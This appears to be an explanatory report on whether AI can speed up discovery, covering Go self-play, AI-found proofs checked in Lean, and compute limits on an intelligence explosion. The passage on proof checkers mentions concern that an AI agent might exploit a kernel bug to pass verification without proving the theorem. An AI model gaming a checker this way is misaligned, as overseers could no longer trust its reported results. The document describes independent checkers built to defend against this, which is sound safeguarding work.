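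The examples are persuasive about people. Romans never replaced their cumbersome numerals with a system like the one children now learn in primary school. The engineers who put astronauts on the Moon had the money to blow up rockets until they learned how to build them. Physicists once made discoveries with equipment in the back garden, but now they need machines that cost billions. The essay's question is whether you would rather have every research paper of the next fifty years today or an IQ of 200.

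The technical part of the case rests on *scaling laws*, the patterns that researchers have found in how language models improve. In a common form, the error in predicting text is roughly:

error = E + a/Nˣ + b/Dʸ

N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the amount of text it learns from, and researchers estimate the other quantities from experiments. If D stays fixed, the error can't fall below E + b/Dʸ, however large the model becomes. The essay treats N as thinking and D as observing, and so treats data as a limit on intelligence.

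That step goes too far, because the formula describes how well a model predicts a certain kind of text, and a system can discover things without predicting text any better. A mathematician, for example, can prove a new theorem without any new observations. The essay treats the game of Go as an exception to the rest of the world because AlphaGo Zero could produce unlimited data by playing itself. How much of the world resembles Go has to be examined field by field and can't be inferred from scaling laws.

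The essay also claims that humans and chimpanzees differ little or not at all in individual intelligence. This is hard to believe, because children learned the odd-one-out test much faster and the bonobo fell far behind a child with similar language training. In the comments, the essay's author argues that a chimpanzee's brain should be large enough to read and write, if somebody could work out how to train it. A chimpanzee has roughly 33 trillion connections between brain cells, about a third as many as a human, while ChatGPT has between 100 billion and a trillion parameters by the author's estimate. But a connection in a brain may do a very different job from a parameter in a model, and the ability to learn quickly without special training is much of what people mean by intelligence.

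Another reader objected that some people are far better than others at using what they copy, and that not every physicist of the time could have discovered relativity. The author replied that physics would not still be Newtonian if Einstein had died as a baby, and that somebody else might have discovered relativity within about five years. Both may be right. Five years is short in the history of physics, but a system that saved five years on each of thousands of discoveries at once would greatly speed up technology.

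The essay concludes that AI will gain power slowly but could still be dangerous. It predicts that a group of AI systems that could learn from one another would develop its own culture, and describes this as the main danger.

### Debates inside a model

Evans and colleagues argue that each great advance in the history of intelligence came from a new way of combining minds rather than from better individual brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions handle problems that none of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without knowing how the economy worked. They expect AI to continue this pattern through large mixed societies of people and machines.

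Writing and bureaucracy fit the pattern well, because brains hardly changed when people invented them. The earlier history fits less well. Human brains grew to three times the size of chimpanzee brains, so better brains and better ways of sharing knowledge developed together.

Their newest evidence comes from *reasoning models*, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Evans and colleagues report that two of these, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, not only think for longer but also write steps that resemble a conversation between people with different views who question and correct each other. The researchers call this a "society of thought". When they prompted models to reason in this way and strengthened the tendency, the models did better on hard problems. This kind of conversation also became more common when developers rewarded models only for correct answers,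 without asking for debate.

The experiment in which researchers strengthened the conversational style of reasoning is good evidence that the style helps these models. How the style emerged is weaker evidence about intelligence in general, because the models had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, full of arguments, interviews and corrections. Rewarding correct answers may have made them use a habit they had picked up from people. To test whether good reasoning is social by nature, researchers would need to train a model on material without debates and see whether it invented them.

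The results also don't show how human intelligence arose. They concern how a finished model uses what it knows, whereas the historical claim is about how people came to know more over thousands of years. The voices in a society of thought all come from one model and share its knowledge, so none of them has observations or experimental results that the others lack. The finding also suggests that one system can get some of the benefits of discussion on its own, which in one respect favours a lone reasoner.

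### Henrich's view of AI

In the March 2025 interview *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Henrich that future AI systems could copy everything they know, share thoughts without words, and exist in enormous numbers. Compared with them, Patel said, people would be like the isolated population of Tasmania. He asked whether Henrich shouldn't expect AI to transform the world, if the size and connections of a collective brain matter as much as Henrich believes.

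Henrich agreed that AI had great potential to expand the collective brain, but said he had no strong opinions about how far this would go. He was most interested in using AI to help groups of people solve problems, because people have things they want to invent. He also wondered what would happen when developers ran out of training data.

Several of his other doubts were about variety. Many inventions began as copying mistakes that worked better than the original. Chance meetings matter too. Henrich described a study of Silicon Valley in which companies were more likely to cite each other's patents if their employees went to the same coffee shops. Wars, pandemics and bad weather also bring societies new problems and new information. A large population of identical systems might copy perfectly, have no chance meetings, and settle into one way of doing things.

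Patel suggested that digital copying could increase variety instead. If a team of AI systems worked unusually well, its owners could make a thousand copies and set them to work on different problems, while trying other teams with different habits. Henrich found this interesting but worried that a team ideal today might be badly suited to the world ten years later. He thought keeping many different versions could solve the problem.

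People find it hard to combine accurate copying with useful mistakes, because an apprentice who changes a method may lose the original. A digital system can store the original exactly, experiment on a copy, and easily add random variation. This addresses Henrich's worry about lost copying errors better than his worry about shocks, because a random change inside a program, unlike a new disease, gives researchers no new information about the outside world.

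Henrich also doubted that AI would have invented some of the institutions that made societies more innovative. He argues that the medieval Church transformed European society by breaking up large kin groups, although nobody had planned that result. Societies learned what worked by living with the results for centuries. An AI system could suggest thousands of new institutions in an afternoon, but people would still have to try them to find out which ones worked.

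### Why neither account settles the matter

Even if superior reasoning was what set humans apart, a machine that reasoned better than humans might make little difference in a field where people have already drawn most of the conclusions that the evidence allows. Further progress there would have to wait for new measurements.

Suppose that culture was what mattered. People depend on culture partly because of limits that a machine may not share. Human brains must fit inside a skull, and people forget much of what they learn and die after a few decades. Children have to start from the beginning, and nobody can copy an expert's knowledge straight into an apprentice. A digital system can keep growing as long as its owners can pay for the hardware, and it can pass on everything it has learned to a new copy. It would need to learn from people at first, but it might then build up in one system the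 kind of knowledge that has taken humans many generations to accumulate.

In the wheel experiments, each person inherited only two of the previous person's results. A single program could make all of a chain's attempts and remember every one.

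## Go and mathematics: fields where reasoning can be checked by computer

In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI company, built AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules of the board game Go and learned by playing millions of games against itself. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. People have studied the game for well over two thousand years. After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, the year before.

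### Learning Go from random moves

AlphaGo Zero used a neural network that takes a position and gives a probability p for each possible move, along with a prediction v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. At first these numbers were meaningless, so the program played almost at random. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, describe how it improved:

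1. Before each move, the program searched about 1,600 continuations, favouring moves that the network rated highly or that the search had rarely tried.
2. It chose a move according to how often the search had tried each one. These frequencies, π, were usually a better guide than the network's own probabilities, because they took later moves into account.
3. At the end of the game, the rules determined the result z, which was −1 or +1.
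4. Training adjusted the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z. The program then played more games with the new network.

Apart from a term that kept the network's parameters small, training reduced this quantity:

(z − v)² − Σ π · log p

The first part is small when the network predicts the winner correctly, and the second is small when it gives high probabilities to the moves the search ranked highly. The network was therefore always copying a slightly better version of itself, one that had time to search.

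The program played 4.9 million games in three days, which would take a person playing five games a day about 2,700 years. The program then beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. That version had learned from human games, but it also had an older network design, so the score doesn't show how much the human games mattered. AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it had the same network design and learning method, but started from human games and used some features that programmers had chosen by hand. A larger AlphaGo Zero that had played 29 million games in 40 days beat Master 89–11.

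DeepMind also trained a similar network purely to imitate human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it after less than a day of training. AlphaGo Zero clearly did not need human games. It is less clear that starting from human games does lasting harm, since AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero may have had different amounts of training.

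AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people knew about Go. After three hours of training it was capturing stones greedily, like a beginner, and by 19 hours its play took account of territory and of which groups of stones could survive. It found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, then dropped some of them for variations people had not used. It was slow to learn ladders, long zigzag captures that human beginners learn early.

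Professionals then learned from programs like this one. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using a superhuman program to judge their quality. Players made significantly better decisions after such programs appeared. They also played more previously unrecorded moves, and the quality of those moves improved. A program of this kind will naturally rate moves that imitate similar programs highly, but it is so much stronger than any human that its ratings are hard to dispute. Go programs show which moves lead to a win without explaining why, so the professionals, like participants in the wheel experiments, inherited better examples and had to work out the reasons for themselves.

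### Can experience replace human text?

AlphaGo Zero could do without human knowledge because a computer can simulate Go perfectly with almost no computation. Every game also has a winner, so even random play gives the network something to learn from.

A program that learns by playing itself can have weaknesses even after unlimited games, because it trains only on the positions it tends to reach. In *Adversarial policies beat superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to exploit KataGo, a later program that had also learned by self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games by steering them into an unusual kind of position, and people could learn the same method.

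Language models face a shortage of new human writing. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of usable public text. They expected developers to use it all up sometime between 2026 and 2032. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past this limit "relatively smoothly" by training systems on data the systems generate by acting in simulations and in the real world.

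Mathematics is one of the best places to try this, because a computer can check a proof. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, trained on millions of mathematical statements. Each time it proved or disproved one, it learned from the steps that worked. But it began with human mathematics. Unlike a random game of Go, which always produces a winner, a random series of logical steps almost never proves a theorem anyone has asked about. A proof checker also can't identify which theorems are worth proving.

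Experience that a system generates itself can replace a lot of human text in fields where its work can be checked quickly and reliably. In other fields, the system has to wait for people to judge its work or for an experiment to finish.

### How Lean checks a proof

Most published proofs leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, every step has to follow from a definition, an axiom or something already proved. Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013, according to the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops it.

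To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, you first define an even number as one that equals 2k for some whole number k. You then show that the sum of two even numbers, 2m and 2n, is 2(m + n). Lean accepts this because it already has a proof of the rule for taking out a common factor. If you wrote only that the result was obvious, Lean would reject the proof. People and AI systems can save work by using Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

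A small program called the *kernel* does the final check. People also run independently written checkers, since the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Using several checkers became more important in 2026, because AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unprompted, but created a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false result.

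A valid proof is no use if it proves the wrong statement. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposed for any proof that AI writes in Lean:

- Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the theorem?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that exact statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

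Computers can answer the last three. The first still needs people who understand the subject.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. The hypothesis says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every value of s at which this function equals zero has a real part of ½. If this is true, the standard estimate of the number of primes below x is off by less than (√x · ln x)/(8π) once x is above 2,657. For x equal to a trillion, the estimate would be within about 1.1 million of the true number, which is about 37.6 billion.

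On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was found with Claude, the company's AI, and also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These relatives of the zeta function describe, for example, primes with a particular last digit.

The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Suppose you want to show that an equation has few solutions. You construct a polynomial of degree d that is zero at every solution, and zero m times over at each. A polynomial of degree d can't have more than d zeros, counting repeats, so if there are N solutions:

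N · m ≤ d, and therefore N ≤ d/m

A large m gives a strong limit on N. You show that a zero repeats by differentiating the polynomial. But you can't differentiate a whole number, so mathematicians had no obvious way to use the method on ordinary primes.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of Alpöge's account of how he and Claude got around this. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and guided Claude to a setting where something similar might work. There they replaced repeated zeros with a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, or a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge was not an expert in this kind of mathematics and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

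The argument relies heavily on earlier work. Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on a first look, the argument seems to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large effort to connect number theory with symmetric functions. Torres cites another mathematician's view that it uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people could master all of that, so Claude's wide knowledge may have mattered as much as its ability to reason.

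An earlier attempt gives a rough idea of how much Alpöge mattered. In August, Anthropic had Claude work on the hypothesis at the request of Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician and left the mathematical choices to Claude. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and about 60 copies worked together for a day and a half. They found a new lower bound related to the zeta function, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product. So Claude could do original research without an expert, but it proved the hypothesis only when it worked with one. Claude may also have improved by November, so we can't credit the whole difference to Alpöge.

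### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a written version. Outsiders started checking it immediately. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors that day, and that one independent checker checked the full proof in under 28 minutes.

The checkers could also compare Alpöge's code with a trustworthy formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. People had already written this statement for Mathlib, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved exactly this statement. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

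Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a shorter version, also written with Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, puts its length at about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Six checkers accepted the shorter version in a five-hour run.

AI also sped up the checking of an ordinary written proof. On the day Alpöge's proof came out, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page attempt at the same theorem, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that an expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

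### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Less than a month earlier, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had each refuted a central assumption of computer science. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) begins with the question behind that assumption, which is how long it takes to find out whether a logical expression with n variables can be made true by setting each variable to true or false. In the version called 3-SAT, the expression is a list of conditions that must all hold, each with three parts, such as "A or B or not C".

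Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps for n variables, which is more than 10³⁰ when n is 100. Researchers had found methods that take about 1.31ⁿ steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, such improvements have a limit, because every method takes at least about cⁿ steps on the hardest expressions, for some fixed number c above 1. The new algorithms need only 2^o(n) steps, so the exponent becomes a smaller fraction of n as n grows. For any c above 1, they need fewer than cⁿ steps once n is large enough.

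*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) states that a research version of Claude found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. OpenAI announced its result on 26 October, and Anthropic posted its paper the next day, describing the discoveries as independent.

This looks like another of the simultaneous discoveries Henrich describes. Anthropic's paper has 92 references, and both companies' systems had presumably learned from much of the same research. If so, the second system made the discovery more certain without making it happen much sooner.

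The algorithms are theoretical breakthroughs, but OpenAI's has no direct practical use. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even its faster version tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The result could still matter indirectly, because researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems have no fast solution, and they now have reason to re-examine those problems.

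### DeepMind's Cohen–Lenstra proof

Whole numbers split into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If you also allow the square root of −5, then 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors splits further. For each such system, mathematicians measure the failure with a finite collection called the *class group*.

In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted several statistics of these groups. One prediction concerns systems made with the square root of a negative number. It is about how many elements of each class group give the identity, the group's equivalent of 1, when you multiply five copies of the element together. The identity always does, so the count is at least 1, and if any other element does, the count is at least 5. Cohen and Lenstra predicted that the count averages exactly 2, which would mean that at most a quarter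 of these groups have any such element besides the identity.

In December 2026, DeepMind posted a proof. There had been little progress before then, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题* (2026). Two mathematicians had proved the version with three copies instead of five in 1971. For five, nobody had shown even that the average stayed below a fixed limit. The best result, from 2000, allowed it to grow roughly as X^(1/4), where X measures the size of the number systems. When X is a trillion, that would permit an average of about a thousand.

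Two systems of AI agents, Cogentic and Aletheia2, did the work using an internal version of DeepMind's Gemini 4 model. According to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*, Cogentic generated the arguments and translated the main theorems into Lean, which checked them. The only human collaborator was the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

### How much effort did the proofs take?

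The companies have disclosed only some of the information needed to compare these results with human research:

| Result | Time | Tokens written by the AI | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeta lower bound (Claude, August) | 1.5 days for the second attempt | 31 million over both attempts | About 60 |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (Claude, October) | Undisclosed | 14 million | Undisclosed |
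| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude, November) | 41 days, after months of related work | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Cohen–Lenstra (Gemini 4, December) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Fourteen million tokens is roughly ten million words, which would take a person about three months of full-time reading. That is very little text for a result of this importance. But we can't work out how much computing power a system used from the token count alone, because a large model needs more for each token than a small one, and these models' sizes are secret. The count also excludes training the model and any failed attempts at other problems.

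The 41 days run from the first to the last entry in Alpöge's timeline. The first entry is a mathematical result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so a discovery by one company's AI helped another company's AI within weeks. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to reach their result on the Navier–Stokes equations in September. That result also built on earlier human research, so the 88 hours don't include all the work behind it.

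The Riemann hypothesis result, together with the others, is strong evidence that AI has accelerated mathematics. Companies announce their successes, and nobody outside knows how many problems their systems tried and failed to solve. AI might also have solved famous problems that happened to suit it. But the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a test. Mowshowitz notes that in July forecasters expected a solution in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they expected one around 2035. Even if they were too pessimistic about human mathematicians, they had little reason to think people were about to solve it.

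Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case because pure mathematics involves almost no physical work. Only thinking, and the computers that do it, can delay the next attempt. The results show that a second reasoner can speed up a field where thinking is most of the job. They are much weaker evidence about drug development, where it can take years for a good idea to reach a trial.

### Does human understanding now set the pace?

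Computers confirmed the Riemann proof in about a day, but people will take much longer to understand it. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to extract the ideas. Rubinstein has used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide to the proof for the zeta function. The guide relies on thirteen unproved assumptions in place of parts of the argument that he has not yet written out. The page for Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm is labeled "Human understanding: some parts".

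A written paper doesn't always explain the proof that the computer checked. Torres describes research by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof OpenAI released for its Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. The computer had confirmed the theorem, but through a different argument from the one in the paper.

Solving a problem without explaining the solution can also make later progress harder. Tao (2026) warned about this in a post on the Navier–Stokes equations, shortly before OpenAI's announcement. Hard problems give mathematicians a reason to develop new methods. If AI settles one in a way that teaches people little, mathematicians may lose interest before anyone develops those methods. A theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations would be of limited use on its own, because engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how well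 their fluid simulations work.

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say of chess and Go. The comparison is imperfect, since a Go program has a single fixed goal, while mathematicians also decide which questions to ask and which concepts to use. But human play improved after Go programs became superhuman, and mathematicians may find it easier to learn from AI, because they can ask a system to explain its proof or write a clearer one. The shorter Riemann proof came out in two editions, and the one meant to be readable has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact one.

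For now, a lack of human understanding doesn't seem to limit how fast AI produces theorems. DeepMind posted its Cohen–Lenstra proof twelve days after the Riemann proof came out, while mathematicians were still trying to understand the earlier one. An AI system can also use a theorem that Lean has checked to prove another, whether or not anyone understands why the first is true.

Human understanding still affects which problems AI solves and what people can do with the answers. Alpöge's knowledge of the subject helped Claude reach the right setting for the Riemann proof, although Claude's work on 3-SAT shows that such guidance isn't always necessary. Somebody also has to check that a formal statement means what it should. This is easy for a famous hypothesis already in Mathlib and harder for a new theory whose definitions nobody has examined. Before a theorem can improve technology, an engineer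 or an AI system has to recognise a problem it helps solve.

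## AI research: does computing power limit the speed-up?

AI research suits a digital reasoner because nearly all of the work happens inside computers, and it is the field where an intelligence explosion could begin. But it needs computing power both to run the AI researchers and to run their experiments. An AI system can check a new step in a proof in seconds. To test an idea for a better way to train language models, it has to train some models, which takes chips, electricity and time.

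Denain and Wu of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, point out that the training run behind a released model is only the last step in developing it. The company first runs experiments at various scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases.

Suppose a company adds a hundred AI researchers for every human one but gets no additional chips for experiments. The AI researchers can still help by choosing experiments more carefully and catching mistakes before a run starts. But they will have far more ideas than the company can test, so most of those ideas will have to wait.

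Researchers at OpenAI may already have such a queue. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company restricted work on its Astra models in August for security reasons. Within a week, the computing power used for training and experiments with those models fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so researchers evidently had other experiments they wanted to run.

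### How far can thinking replace experiments?

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let C be the amount of thinking and K the computing power available for experiments, both starting at 1. If σ stays the same however much of each input there is, research effort S is:

S = [γ · C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · K^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ sets how much thinking counts relative to experiments. At σ = 1 the last exponent involves division by zero, but as σ nears 1 the formula approaches S = C^γ · K^(1−γ), the version MacAskill and Moorhouse use.

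Now give both inputs equal weight, so that γ is ½, and let thinking rise 100-fold while K stays at 1:

- If σ = 0.5, S = 1/(½ · 1/100 + ½ · 1), which is about 2.
- If σ = 1, S = √100 = 10.
- If σ = 2, S = (½ · √100 + ½ · 1)² = 5.5², which is about 30.

The same calculation for a smaller rise and for an unlimited one gives:

| Elasticity σ | Thinking rises 4-fold | Thinking rises 100-fold | Unlimited thinking |
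|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 2.25 | 30 | No limit |

If σ is 0.5, most of the benefit comes from the first few doublings in the number of researchers, and a million AI researchers would achieve hardly more than a hundred. If the numbers of researchers and experiments both rose 100-fold, research effort would rise 100-fold for any value of σ.

### What AI companies' spending suggests

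Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. A company that wants the most research for its money will buy more of an input when it becomes cheaper, and how much more depends on σ:

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + a constant

K is computing power for research, H is the number of staff, w is their average pay and r is the price of computing power. If the price of computing power halves relative to pay, w/r doubles. Computing power per employee, K/H, then rises to about 1.4 times its previous level if σ is 0.5, doubles if σ is 1 and quadruples if σ is 2.

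Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. At that value, halving the relative price of computing power would lead a company to use about six times as much of it per employee. If this estimate is right, thinking can replace a great deal of experimental computing.

Their second version counts experiments instead of raw computing power. Frontier models, the most advanced at any time, keep getting larger, so an experiment on something close to a frontier model needs more chips every year. The number of such experiments that a company can afford is:

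E = x · (computing power for research)/(computing power for training frontier models)

The factor x accounts for researchers running tests on smaller AI models. If they can learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. With experiments counted this way, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking adds nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

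The two versions use data from the same companies and years, but their results differ because the price of computing power fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. For example, if computing power becomes ten times cheaper but frontier models need a hundred times as much of it, a frontier experiment costs ten times as much. Over the years that Whitfill and Wu studied, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power rather than staff. In the first version, they were switching to the input that was getting cheaper, so computing power seems easy to substitute for staff. In the second, they were spending more on the input whose price was rising fastest, so staff apparently couldn't replace it.

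This decides whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion through better software alone, with no new hardware and no more human researchers. In terms of the report's parallel exponent λ and difficulty exponent β, Whitfill and Wu's conditions are:

- If σ is above 1, λ has to be greater than β. Extra AI researchers then add to progress faster than discoveries get harder.
- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, which means that each advance makes the next proportional advance easier.

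Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible, because it would have allowed progress to explode even with a fixed number of human researchers and no help from AI. So an explosion is possible under their first estimate and very unlikely under their second.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two models. The first has better data behind it, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of frontier models should not have changed the answer. The second depends on a very rough assumption, that every company in every year spent a third as much on research computing as on training. That ratio comes from one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Applying it everywhere makes the number of frontier experiments constant, apart from changes in x, so the data can't show how companies respond when that number changes.

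If the ratio really was constant, though, and people's thinking could not replace experiments at all, then research effort stayed flat for a decade, however many researchers the companies hired. Progress should have slowed as discoveries got harder. Yet Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance kept falling by a factor of about three a year. Either companies were running more frontier experiments than a constant ratio implies, or their researchers were learning more from each one.

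### Can smaller experiments replace large ones?

Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, are among the main defenders of the view that software alone might be enough for an intelligence explosion. One reply to the worry that computing power would limit the speed-up is that AI researchers could use it more efficiently. They could compare thousands of ideas before running any experiments, test the best on small models, and use large models only for the few that still looked promising.

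In Whitfill and Wu's second version, this would raise x. A fixed x makes no difference to whether an explosion can happen. But if AI researchers became ten times better than people at learning from small models, they could in effect run ten times as many experiments without new chips. The low estimate of σ would then be a poor guide, because it comes from years when people did the extrapolating.

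Better algorithms ease the limit on computing power only for questions that researchers can settle on models well behind the frontier. They let the same chips train more models of a given ability, but they also let the company train a better frontier model. Whitfill and Wu note that these effects cancel out, so the number of frontier experiments stays the same.

Some improvements need no new training run. In a 2023 paper, Davidson and three colleagues argued that developers can improve AI capabilities significantly "without expensive retraining". For instance, a developer can change the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. But the philosopher Toby Ord points out that a model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold will probably run out of improvements soon unless the model also gets better.

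Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a small-scale experiment in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between how well the strong model performed under weak supervision and how well it performed after learning from correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, their result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. This is only one case, but if such failures are common, the agents will need large experiments too.

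### More researchers or more capable ones

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) is about the other use of computing power, running the AI researchers. Tadepalli distinguishes *efficiency*, how much research AI does per unit of computing power, from *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do at all. With a fixed number of chips and human researchers, progress keeps accelerating only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough.

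If AI could do almost every research task but always needed the same amount of computing power to run, a company's existing chips would support a fixed number of AI researchers, whose progress would slow as discoveries got harder. Greater efficiency would let the same chips run more researchers, much as population growth adds human ones.

Tadepalli measures this by asking how many times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If the answer is more than one, the research expands its own workforce by more than the next round of discoveries requires. In recent years efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold. Comparing the logarithms gives:

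ln 2.5 / ln 2.4 ≈ 0.92/0.86 ≈ 1.07

(The second ratio uses unrounded growth rates.) So efficiency is only just above the threshold. Earlier estimates of the same quantity vary widely. For example, Davidson and Houlden at Forethought put it at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

To measure capability, Tadepalli uses the *time horizon* from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Using METR's collection of tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that until then only humans could do. After removing the growth that came from more computing power, Tadepalli gets a return on capability of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1.

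Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli warns against treating 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on which values the simulations draw. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from about 9% a year to more than threefold. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

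The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so it tracks the growth of C in the formula but not K. If experiments are hard to replace, progress would stall in some of the cases where the simulations end in an explosion, so the 49% figure is better read as a result about the supply of AI researchers than about AI progress as a whole.

Other omissions may lead the model to underestimate the speed-up. The model always leaves some tasks for humans, so it can't represent fully automated research. It also treats an AI system with better judgement than any human researcher only as a more efficient worker, although such a system might choose experiments so well that it needed far fewer of them.

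### How short can a generation be?

Even a company with plenty of chips has to wait for a training run to finish. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, August 2026) examines how this wait affects the speed of progress. Ord calls the time from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build the *generation time*.

In most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion, each improvement speeds up research immediately, and growth that is faster than exponential usually reaches infinity at a definite date. Such a model may still describe a long period of acceleration, even though nobody expects AI to become infinitely capable. Ord shows that the infinite result disappears if every generation of AI takes at least some minimum time, because only finitely many generations then fit into any finite period, and each adds only a finite improvement. Growth can reach infinity at a definite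 date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

Suppose each generation is twice as capable as the last, by some measure. If the first takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time is:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

Infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. If no generation can take less than a month, the first four still take 22.5 months, but the fifth takes a month instead of about three weeks, and each later one also takes a month. Capability then doubles every month, which is extremely fast, but the growth rate stops rising.

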